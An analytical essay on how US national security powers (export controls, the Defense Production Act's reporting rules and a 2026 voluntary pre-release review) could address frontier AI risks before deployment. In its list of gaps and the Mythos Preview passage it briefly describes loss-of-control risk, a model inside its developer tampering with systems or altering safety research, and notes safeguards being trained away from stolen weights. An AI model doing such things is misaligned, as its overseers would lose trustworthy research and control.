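# Export controls and national security law as tools against the risks of frontier AI models

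## Why some AI risks arise before any regulated use, and which powers could reach them

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to which foreign countries and people. National security law includes those controls, along with powers to collect information from industry, screen foreign investment, protect secrets and exclude risky suppliers. Governments designed most of these powers for weapons, factories and telecommunications equipment. Since 2023 the United States has also applied some of them to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

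Some AI risks arise before any regulated use partly because many AI laws are use-based rules, whose duties depend on what people do with an AI system, such as hiring or lending. Upstream risks arise earlier, when a developer trains, stores, transfers or releases a model.

### Weights, release and training compute

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

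Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the provider's servers, and customers get hosted access, meaning they send requests to the model over a network. The difference matters for law because a company can cut off a hosted customer but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws often set thresholds by compute, such as 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

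### How a use-based rule works

A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Point 4(a) of the Act's *Annex III*, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems intended for recruiting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The company that develops the program and sells it under its own name is the provider. *Article 16* requires the provider to run a quality management system, register the product and, before selling it, put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, which include assigning a competent person to oversee the program, keeping logs for at least six months and telling applicants that the system is helping to decide about them.

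The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards ran late, and the EU amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for stand-alone systems like the hiring program now start on 2 December 2027, as Data Protection Report explained in *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its function and intended purpose. Some months earlier, the developer of the language model underneath the hiring program was still training it, and nobody had yet used it for anything. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A recital extends the exclusion to product development and gives protection of research as the reason.

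Suppose an engineer now copies the weights onto a private drive. Point 4(a) does not apply, because the copying has nothing to do with recruitment. A later sale of the hiring program would not fully close this gap, because according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems have no cybersecurity duty aimed at protecting the underlying model from theft.

Or suppose the developer never sells the model and uses it to write code and run experiments for the next one. The Act can still cover in-house use. A developer that used the model to screen its own job applicants in Europe would probably fall under point 4(a) of Annex III, since the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply for "own use", as Pistillo points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). But Annex III has no entry for programming or AI research.

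### Five gaps

Rules of this kind leave five gaps:

1. Hazards during training and internal use. A model becomes good at breaking into computers during training, and hundreds of employees use it before anyone outside knows that it exists.
2. Theft of weights. An employee copies the file for a foreign intelligence service, which then trains away the safeguards.
3. Misuse by people outside regulated markets. A criminal group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines in a country with no AI law.
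4. Weapons or cyber capability with no listed use. A model can give useful help with a pathogen, and no entry in Annex III covers that ability.
5. Loss of control. A model working inside its developer's systems alters the results of the safety research on which the developer relies.

Much of the public evidence on these gaps comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organizations. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that its ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. When the British government's AI Security Institute gave the model network access and told it to attack, it carried out multi-stage intrusions into vulnerable test networks. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026)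 describes one such test as a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. These were staged trials against weak targets, so they are little guide to how the model would fare against a well-defended company, but they show that a dangerous capability can exist before any customer uses a model in a way that a regulator might list.

Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model from 24 February, about six weeks before the announcement. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give that date in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* and argue that in-house models carry risks of their own. Some lack the public version's safety filters, and they may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights. Delaney and colleagues concede that an outside hacker would probably find an in-house model no easier to steal than a public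 one whose weights the developer keeps, and their concern about theft is with insiders.

The evidence on loss of control is thinner. Anthropic wrote a risk report on the possibility that a model might tamper with its developer's systems or decisions, and said it did not believe Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Still, the Institute for Security and Technology noted in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behavior emerged only afterwards, in monitored work. A legal check at public release would have come even later.

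### AI laws that already go beyond uses

The EU AI Act is only partly based on use. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, mitigate risks from its development as well as its use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. According to the European Commission, these risks include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. The Act therefore covers much of what Annex III leaves out, but only for models on the European market.

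It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that never leaves its developer. The Act applies to AI *systems* once a company puts them into service, but to general-purpose *models* only once a company places them on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those still in research or prototyping. This wording suggests that internal models are excluded, but a recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception covers purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend it to models with systemic risk. Pistillo finds it more persuasive that the Act covers internal models, except in systems built solely for scientific research, but still considers the question open. It is also unclear how far the Act would apply to an American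 developer whose model only engineers in California use.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, address internal use directly. They require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and to send regulators confidential summaries, by default every three months. Neither statute sets a minimum standard for the plan. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that neither defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers a review of safeguards, and that regulators have no independent way to check the summaries.

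Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, using a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as an example. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but to do so they must already know which companies have a model worth asking about. A model used only inside a company has no customers, reviews or press coverage to alert officials to it.

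These laws mostly produce information, much of it written by the developers themselves. None requires a developer to get a license before training a model or sending its weights abroad.

### Statutes, orders, regulations and promises

Four kinds of instrument recur in American policy on frontier models, and they differ in who can undo them.

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It binds companies until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency issues under power that a statute gives it, and a court can set it aside if the agency has gone beyond that power. (In Europe the word means something else: an EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself legislation.)

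An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new power over private companies, so an order that affects them must rest on the Constitution or a statute. It is also easy to reverse. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industry and national defense, to require developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

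Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, voluntarily promising to assess risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. Breaking such a promise usually carries no penalty in itself, though the company may be embarrassed and may face legal trouble if it has misled customers or investors.

### One model's life, and the powers along the way

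An American company might buy chips, train a model, sell access to it, and later publish the weights, taking foreign money and government contracts along the way. Different powers apply at each point. Several belong to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

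| Stage | What happens | US powers that could act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A developer buys or rents advanced chips | The EAR, for chips going abroad; DPA surveys of industry |
| Training | The weights take shape and new capabilities appear | DPA demands for information; emergency powers, on a contested reading |
| Stored weights | The file sits on company servers, where staff or intruders might copy it | The EAR, if the file goes abroad or to a foreign person inside the United States; security terms in defense contracts; facility clearances, which let a company hold classified information and bring security duties |
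| Hosted access | Customers use the model over a network | The EAR, to a disputed extent; sanctions on particular users under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) |
| Publication | Anyone can download the weights | Voluntary government testing beforehand; secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data; export controls hardly apply afterwards |
| Ownership | A foreign investor buys a stake | Review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) |
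| Procurement | A public agency or company buys a model, perhaps a foreign one | Conditions on federal contracts; Commerce Department rules on information technology linked to foreign adversaries (the ICTS rules) |

Most of the stronger powers apply only when something crosses a border, a foreign party is involved, or there is a government contract. Few of them apply to a company that trains a model in the United States with American money and uses it only there.

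### Why the old statutes were available

Congress had passed no general statute on frontier models when officials began to worry about them. The laws available to officials came from earlier emergencies and delegate power broadly. Congress first enacted the DPA during the Korean War and has since repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense", which now includes critical infrastructure and homeland security. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The EAR cover software and data as well as physical goods, and BIS can add items to its control list without a new vote in Congress. After declaring an emergency, the president has broad economic powers under IEEPA. These statutes let officials decide later which technology or foreign threat calls for action, so they do not depend on a list of uses as the AI Act's high-risk regime does.

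That breadth explains why presidents use these laws, but it doesn't make them a good fit. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) assessed whether each law could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips and the creation and spread of frontier models. They concluded that the laws could not, though they rated the DPA and the EAR among the most promising. They considered CFIUS unlikely to serve directly, and they thought that a licensing program for such an important technology should not, in most cases, come from the president alone.

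Ball and Frazier reached a similar view in May 2026 on a narrower question, whether the president could force developers to submit models for government vetting. They found no clear basis for this in the DPA and thought courts would probably reject the stretched readings of IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 that it would need. Their alternative was voluntary testing, which requires no new legal power and works for as long as developers agree to it.

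## Making developers report: the Defense Production Act and the 2023 executive order

Voluntary testing shows officials only the models that developers choose to submit. To learn what else is being trained, a government needs the power to compel developers to report, and the Biden administration relied on section 705 of the DPA for that power. BIS used it to survey AI companies in January 2024, and that September it proposed requiring them to report every quarter. Section 705 has outlasted the 2023 executive order behind both steps, but it will expire unless Congress extends it again.

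### The information power in section 705

Under the U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may demand information and reports from any person, require them to keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take their sworn testimony. The person need not hold a government contract or send anything abroad, so the power can apply to a company that trains and uses a model only in the United States. The information must be necessary or appropriate to administering or enforcing the Defense Production Act (DPA), but the statute lets the president decide whether it is. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

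The government normally uses section 705 for such studies. A 2012 executive order delegated the president's power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS. BIS sends questionnaires to the firms in an industry, usually because the military, NASA or another agency wants to know whether it can rely on them. Most of the questions concern staff, suppliers, finances, production and research. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations about obstacles to using 3D printing in defense production.

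Before the questions go out, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second requirement was easy to meet for frontier models in 2024, when no agency collected such data. A developer might now cite the summaries it sends to state regulators under the California and New York laws, but those cover much less than BIS wanted to know.

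If a person defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 also allows an injunction against anyone who violates the act. Willful failure to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. That amount is trivial for a large AI company, so enforcement depends mostly on the court order and the threat of prison for an executive.

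Section 705 also protects the information companies hand over. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the president considers the information confidential, officials may not disclose it unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. This protection matters a good deal to developers with valuable training methods, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the government has learned.

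### What section 4.2 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two groups to report under the Defense Production Act (Federal Register, 2023).

Companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to develop them, made up the first group. The order used that term for broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Safeguards did not take a model out of the definition. These companies had to report:

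- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This requirement had a gap, because a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

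The second, wider group was any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model of their own. Another part of section 4.2, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, relied on IEEPA instead of the DPA.

The order set interim thresholds for which models and clusters had to be reported, and told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. BIS proposed changing some of them in 2024.

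| Trigger | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on any data | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run, including runs planned within six months |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | BIS planned a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, "without sparsity" |
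| Network between the machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location of the machines | A single data center | No such condition |

### From one survey to quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

A one-time survey of known companies goes out of date quickly and misses any developer that BIS has not heard of. This is another case of Kwon and Casper's circular problem, that officials must know about a model before they can ask about it. The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September would have required any American person or company above a threshold, and anyone else located in the United States, to report without being asked.

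Under the proposal, a developer would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run or cluster above the thresholds in the past quarter or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions covering at least the subjects in the executive order. The developer would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

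BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden compared with the cost of a frontier model.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, now describes the order as defunct. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but it could not repeal section 705, and the delegation to the Commerce Department came from a 2012 order. A president who wanted another AI survey would therefore not need a new statute while the DPA is in force.

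### Working out the thresholds

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

Take a model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens:

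6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

The model is 2 percent over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would use 9.6 × 10^25 operations and fall below it, although its capabilities would probably be about the same. The result also depends on how operations are counted. BIS specified that a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would get about half the total and conclude that it had nothing to report.

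The model's design affects the estimate more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those active parameters. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active, the same training would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations.

The order set the reporting threshold for biology models a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous in biology without being large. A model with 20 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold of 10^23 operations after training on about 850 billion tokens of genetic or protein sequence.

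The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip when Biden signed the order, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach the threshold. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern. At that rate, about 50,500 chips would be enough. The executive order did not specify which rate to use. BIS specified the rate "without sparsity", which exempted clusters of between about 50,500 and 101,000 H100s that might have counted before. Neither text specified the number format, however, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit.

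A cluster of this size could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days. Real training runs achieve much less than their chips' theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of that maximum, the same run would take about 29 days, and a cluster a tenth of the size would need about 290. The cluster threshold therefore covered only the largest sites, and a developer willing to train for longer could cross the model threshold on a cluster that nobody had to report.

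### Frontier models below the threshold

BIS intended the threshold to cover future models. In September 2024 it said that all or nearly all models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. One might have expected frontier models to be far above that number by the end of 2026.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 order. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the same figure. The count includes the later stages of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post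 also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed as an outsider that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure also covers only one company. But it shows that a frontier model can fall below the threshold, and a reporting rule should cover such models.

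How much BIS would have missed depends on the developer. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to notify BIS if it had even one training run or cluster above a threshold. BIS would then have asked about the company's dual-use foundation models in general, a category defined without a compute threshold. A large developer with one run above the threshold would therefore have had to answer questions about its smaller models too. The developer most likely to avoid reporting was one that trained efficiently, kept every run below 10^26 operations and rented its chips. The cloud company that owned the cluster would have had to report it, but it is doubtful that a tenant would have "come into possession" of a cluster by renting time on it.

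The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold, as the order allowed. The EU AI Act already presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. But any fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. In a hypothetical example from Nesov, a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations, then better methods triple efficiency and a developer can build an equally capable model with 10^26. The threshold would have to fall by the same factor to catch the same capability, and each cut would bring in more companies whose models pose little risk. A threshold could be tied to capability instead, but then officials would learn of a model only after someone had tested it.

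Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power, so a threshold based on it would not go out of date as a compute threshold does. But it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a reporting rule based on loss alone would miss a model that became dangerous at that stage.

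### Was a production law the right tool?

Critics objected that Biden had turned a law on defense production into one on AI safety. A Mercatus Center critique pointed out that the executive order's testing and reporting requirements rested on a Cold War statute about national defense.

The complaint is part of a longer argument about the DPA. In *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-wider definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. There are plenty of recent examples. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money was going to a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. But subsidies come from a different part of the act than the reporting requirement, so presidents'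 free spending of DPA money does not show that BIS asked AI companies for information it had no right to request.

The objection under section 705 is narrower. The section's first sentence limits the president to information that helps to administer the DPA. Information about a company's output or suppliers plainly qualifies. An official concerned with industrial production has a less obvious need to know whether a model can copy itself or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Those are questions for a safety regulator, which Congress had not created.

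BIS anticipated this in its Federal Register notice. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, radar and security software already used AI and would need frontier models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. These are ordinary questions about a supplier, but BIS needed a longer argument to cover the weapons tests. It said that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models, so officials had to know whether the defense industry needed investment to counter that threat.

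The statute's wording supports BIS. Its definition of national defense includes homeland security, and section 705 lets the president judge what information is appropriate. The section also mentions both reports and regulations, so it is not limited to one-time questionnaires. Past practice gives BIS weaker support. BIS planned to collect the AI reports under its standing clearance for other industry surveys, and noted that some of those surveys include a few non-standard questions. But a quarterly reporting duty that includes questions about self-replication goes well beyond adding a few questions to a survey of manufacturers.

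No court ruled on the reporting requirements before the revocation. The questions about clusters, security and reliability would probably have survived a challenge. The questions about weapons and self-replication, which matter most for upstream risk, were more vulnerable.

### A report orders no fix

If a developer had truthfully told BIS that its new model gave useful help with a pathogen and that 300 employees could copy the weights, BIS could have used section 705 to ask more questions, inspect the premises and take sworn testimony. But it could not have used that section to make the developer restrict access to the weights, add a safeguard or postpone the release. The proposed rule set no standard that a model had to meet, and a court injunction would only have enforced the duty to answer. To require such changes, officials would have needed another power, such as the production orders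 in Title I of the DPA, whose use for that purpose is contested.

The reports might also have come late. If a company had decided in late April to train a model and finished in June, which a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would allow, the April notice would not have mentioned the run. BIS would have learned of it from the notice due on 15 July. The company would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, so the test results might not have arrived until mid-August, when employees could already have been using the model for two months.

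Section 705 allows inspection of a person's "property", which might have let officials demand to test the model themselves. BIS did not propose this, and in 2026 the government sought voluntary access instead. The rule would have given officials early notice of most large training runs, since developers usually plan them well ahead, and a list of companies to ask about them.

### When the power expires

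The DPA has always been temporary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950 and has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The lapses ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. A stopgap law then revived the act until 30 January 2026, and the annual defense bill extended it to 30 September.

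The next extension was shorter still. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a bill text from August, moves the DPA's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported that the House passed the stopgap on 1 September, and Trump signed it the next day. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) does not mention the DPA, but it confirms that the signed law extended two neighboring items in the bill, on cybersecurity information-sharing and a technology fund, to 11 December. The DPA extension almost certainly became law with them. As of 5 December 2026, then, the act had six days left unless Congress renewed it again.

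Section 705 might outlast the rest of the act. It lets the president collect information while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Congressional Research Service's list of provisions exempt from expiry includes the section behind CFIUS and omits section 705, so a developer could argue that section 705 ends with everything else. The government would answer that this reading makes the two extra years meaningless, and it would probably have the stronger argument. The information must still serve the administration or enforcement of the DPA, however. After a lapse, the government might be able to justify questions about old orders and contracts, but a new survey of AI companies would be much harder to defend.

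## Reviewing a model before release: the voluntary framework of 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration asked developers to let officials test frontier models before release, so that it could learn more about them. It did not revive the reporting requirement. President Trump set up the review in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

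The order cites the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws but no particular statute, so the DPA's expiry doesn't affect it. But officials cannot use the order to make a developer hand over a model.

### The order step by step

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The work fell to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian ones. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

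1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a way of measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
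4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release. A developer that planned to give a group of banks access on 1 October could open the model to officials on 1 September. The order does not limit the time between the banks' access and the public release.

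Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks, use a model to find and repair software flaws before criminals can use it to exploit them. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

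Section 3 also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves all the powers agencies hold under other laws. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not use the order to sue if officials turned the review into a license.

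Breaking Defense (2026) observed that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's role in the system. This is true of the benchmark, because the NSA can set a threshold and judge models against it without anyone's consent. But the NSA needs the developer's help to test a model that is not yet on sale.

### What the White House withheld

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, and on 4 August its staff briefed invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House did not publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. According to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), an official told reporters that unclassified status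 "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gave the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed-weight models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither.
- During the 30 days, companies must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it.
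- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

Waiting until a model is finished limits what the review can do about earlier risks, since the developer's staff may already have used a nearly finished version for weeks. But a finished model is easier to test, and the results are more likely to describe what customers will get.

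The White House also left out open-weight models, although a developer cannot undo the release of a model once its weights are published. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. The exclusion also applies to many of the best Chinese models, which have open weights, but a voluntary American review could hardly have covered them anyway. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

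Companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

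### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The best-documented case came while officials were still writing the framework. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the launch. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

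OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model to only about 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not such severe limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a milder account, in which the company limited the preview at the government's request and "shared with the government" which partners were taking part. The two accounts leave it unclear whether officials could veto partners or were only told who they were.

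On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a "green light", and OpenAI released the model widely the next day. The limited preview had lasted 13 days and followed a month of earlier previews, so the government had about six weeks with the model or OpenAI's plans for it, longer than the order's 30 days.

Whether OpenAI exceeded the limit depends on when the review period began, which nobody had defined. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* noted that the grounds for an extension and the consequences of running out of time were also undefined. It proposed a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model by default. This would prevent indefinite delay but would also pressure officials to object before they had finished testing.

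OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. The company said this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers and companies.

### Why a company might not refuse

OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had withdrawn them from the public. Any developer planning a release that summer knew that officials might respond to a refusal with a similar order.

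The government is also a large customer. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their products, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Refusing a pre-release review would not trigger that rule, because it concerns models the government has already bought. In May the White House cyber office was drafting a plan that would link government use to testing more directly. The Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so a developer that avoided testing would lose public-sector sales.

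Market expectations create pressure more slowly. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. Once most developers do so, a company that skips the review may have to explain why to its customers. The White House added some public pressure in June, when it called on Meta to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others already did (Hale, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*, 2026).

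A developer with no government contracts and no foreign customers or staff would have less to fear from refusing, but hardly any frontier developer fits that description.

### Licensing without a statute

Many critics concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* conceded that no single step amounted to a license, but argued that the administration now decided which standards models had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use them. It also called the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to everyone else.

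The Center is progressive, but critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, called the result an involuntary regime of licensing or preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, criticized officials for not hiring the necessary experts and described the approvals as "almost vibes-based".

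An informal license can be worse for a company than a formal one. A licensing statute would normally set criteria and give an applicant a decision that it could challenge in court, while a developer that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge. The Center for American Progress also worried about favoritism. It gave two hypothetical examples, in which a president gives one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or holds back a competitor of a company in which his family has invested. It proposed a statute that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

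The opposing argument is that the president cannot lawfully go further than a voluntary review. An article in Just Security argued that a mandatory scheme would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, and that courts would quickly block a permit system without plausible statutory backing. A few weeks earlier, Ball and Frazier had found no clear basis for compulsory vetting. If they are right, a president who wants to see models before release has to ask developers for access, and it is unfair to criticize the order for not imposing public rules that only Congress could make binding.

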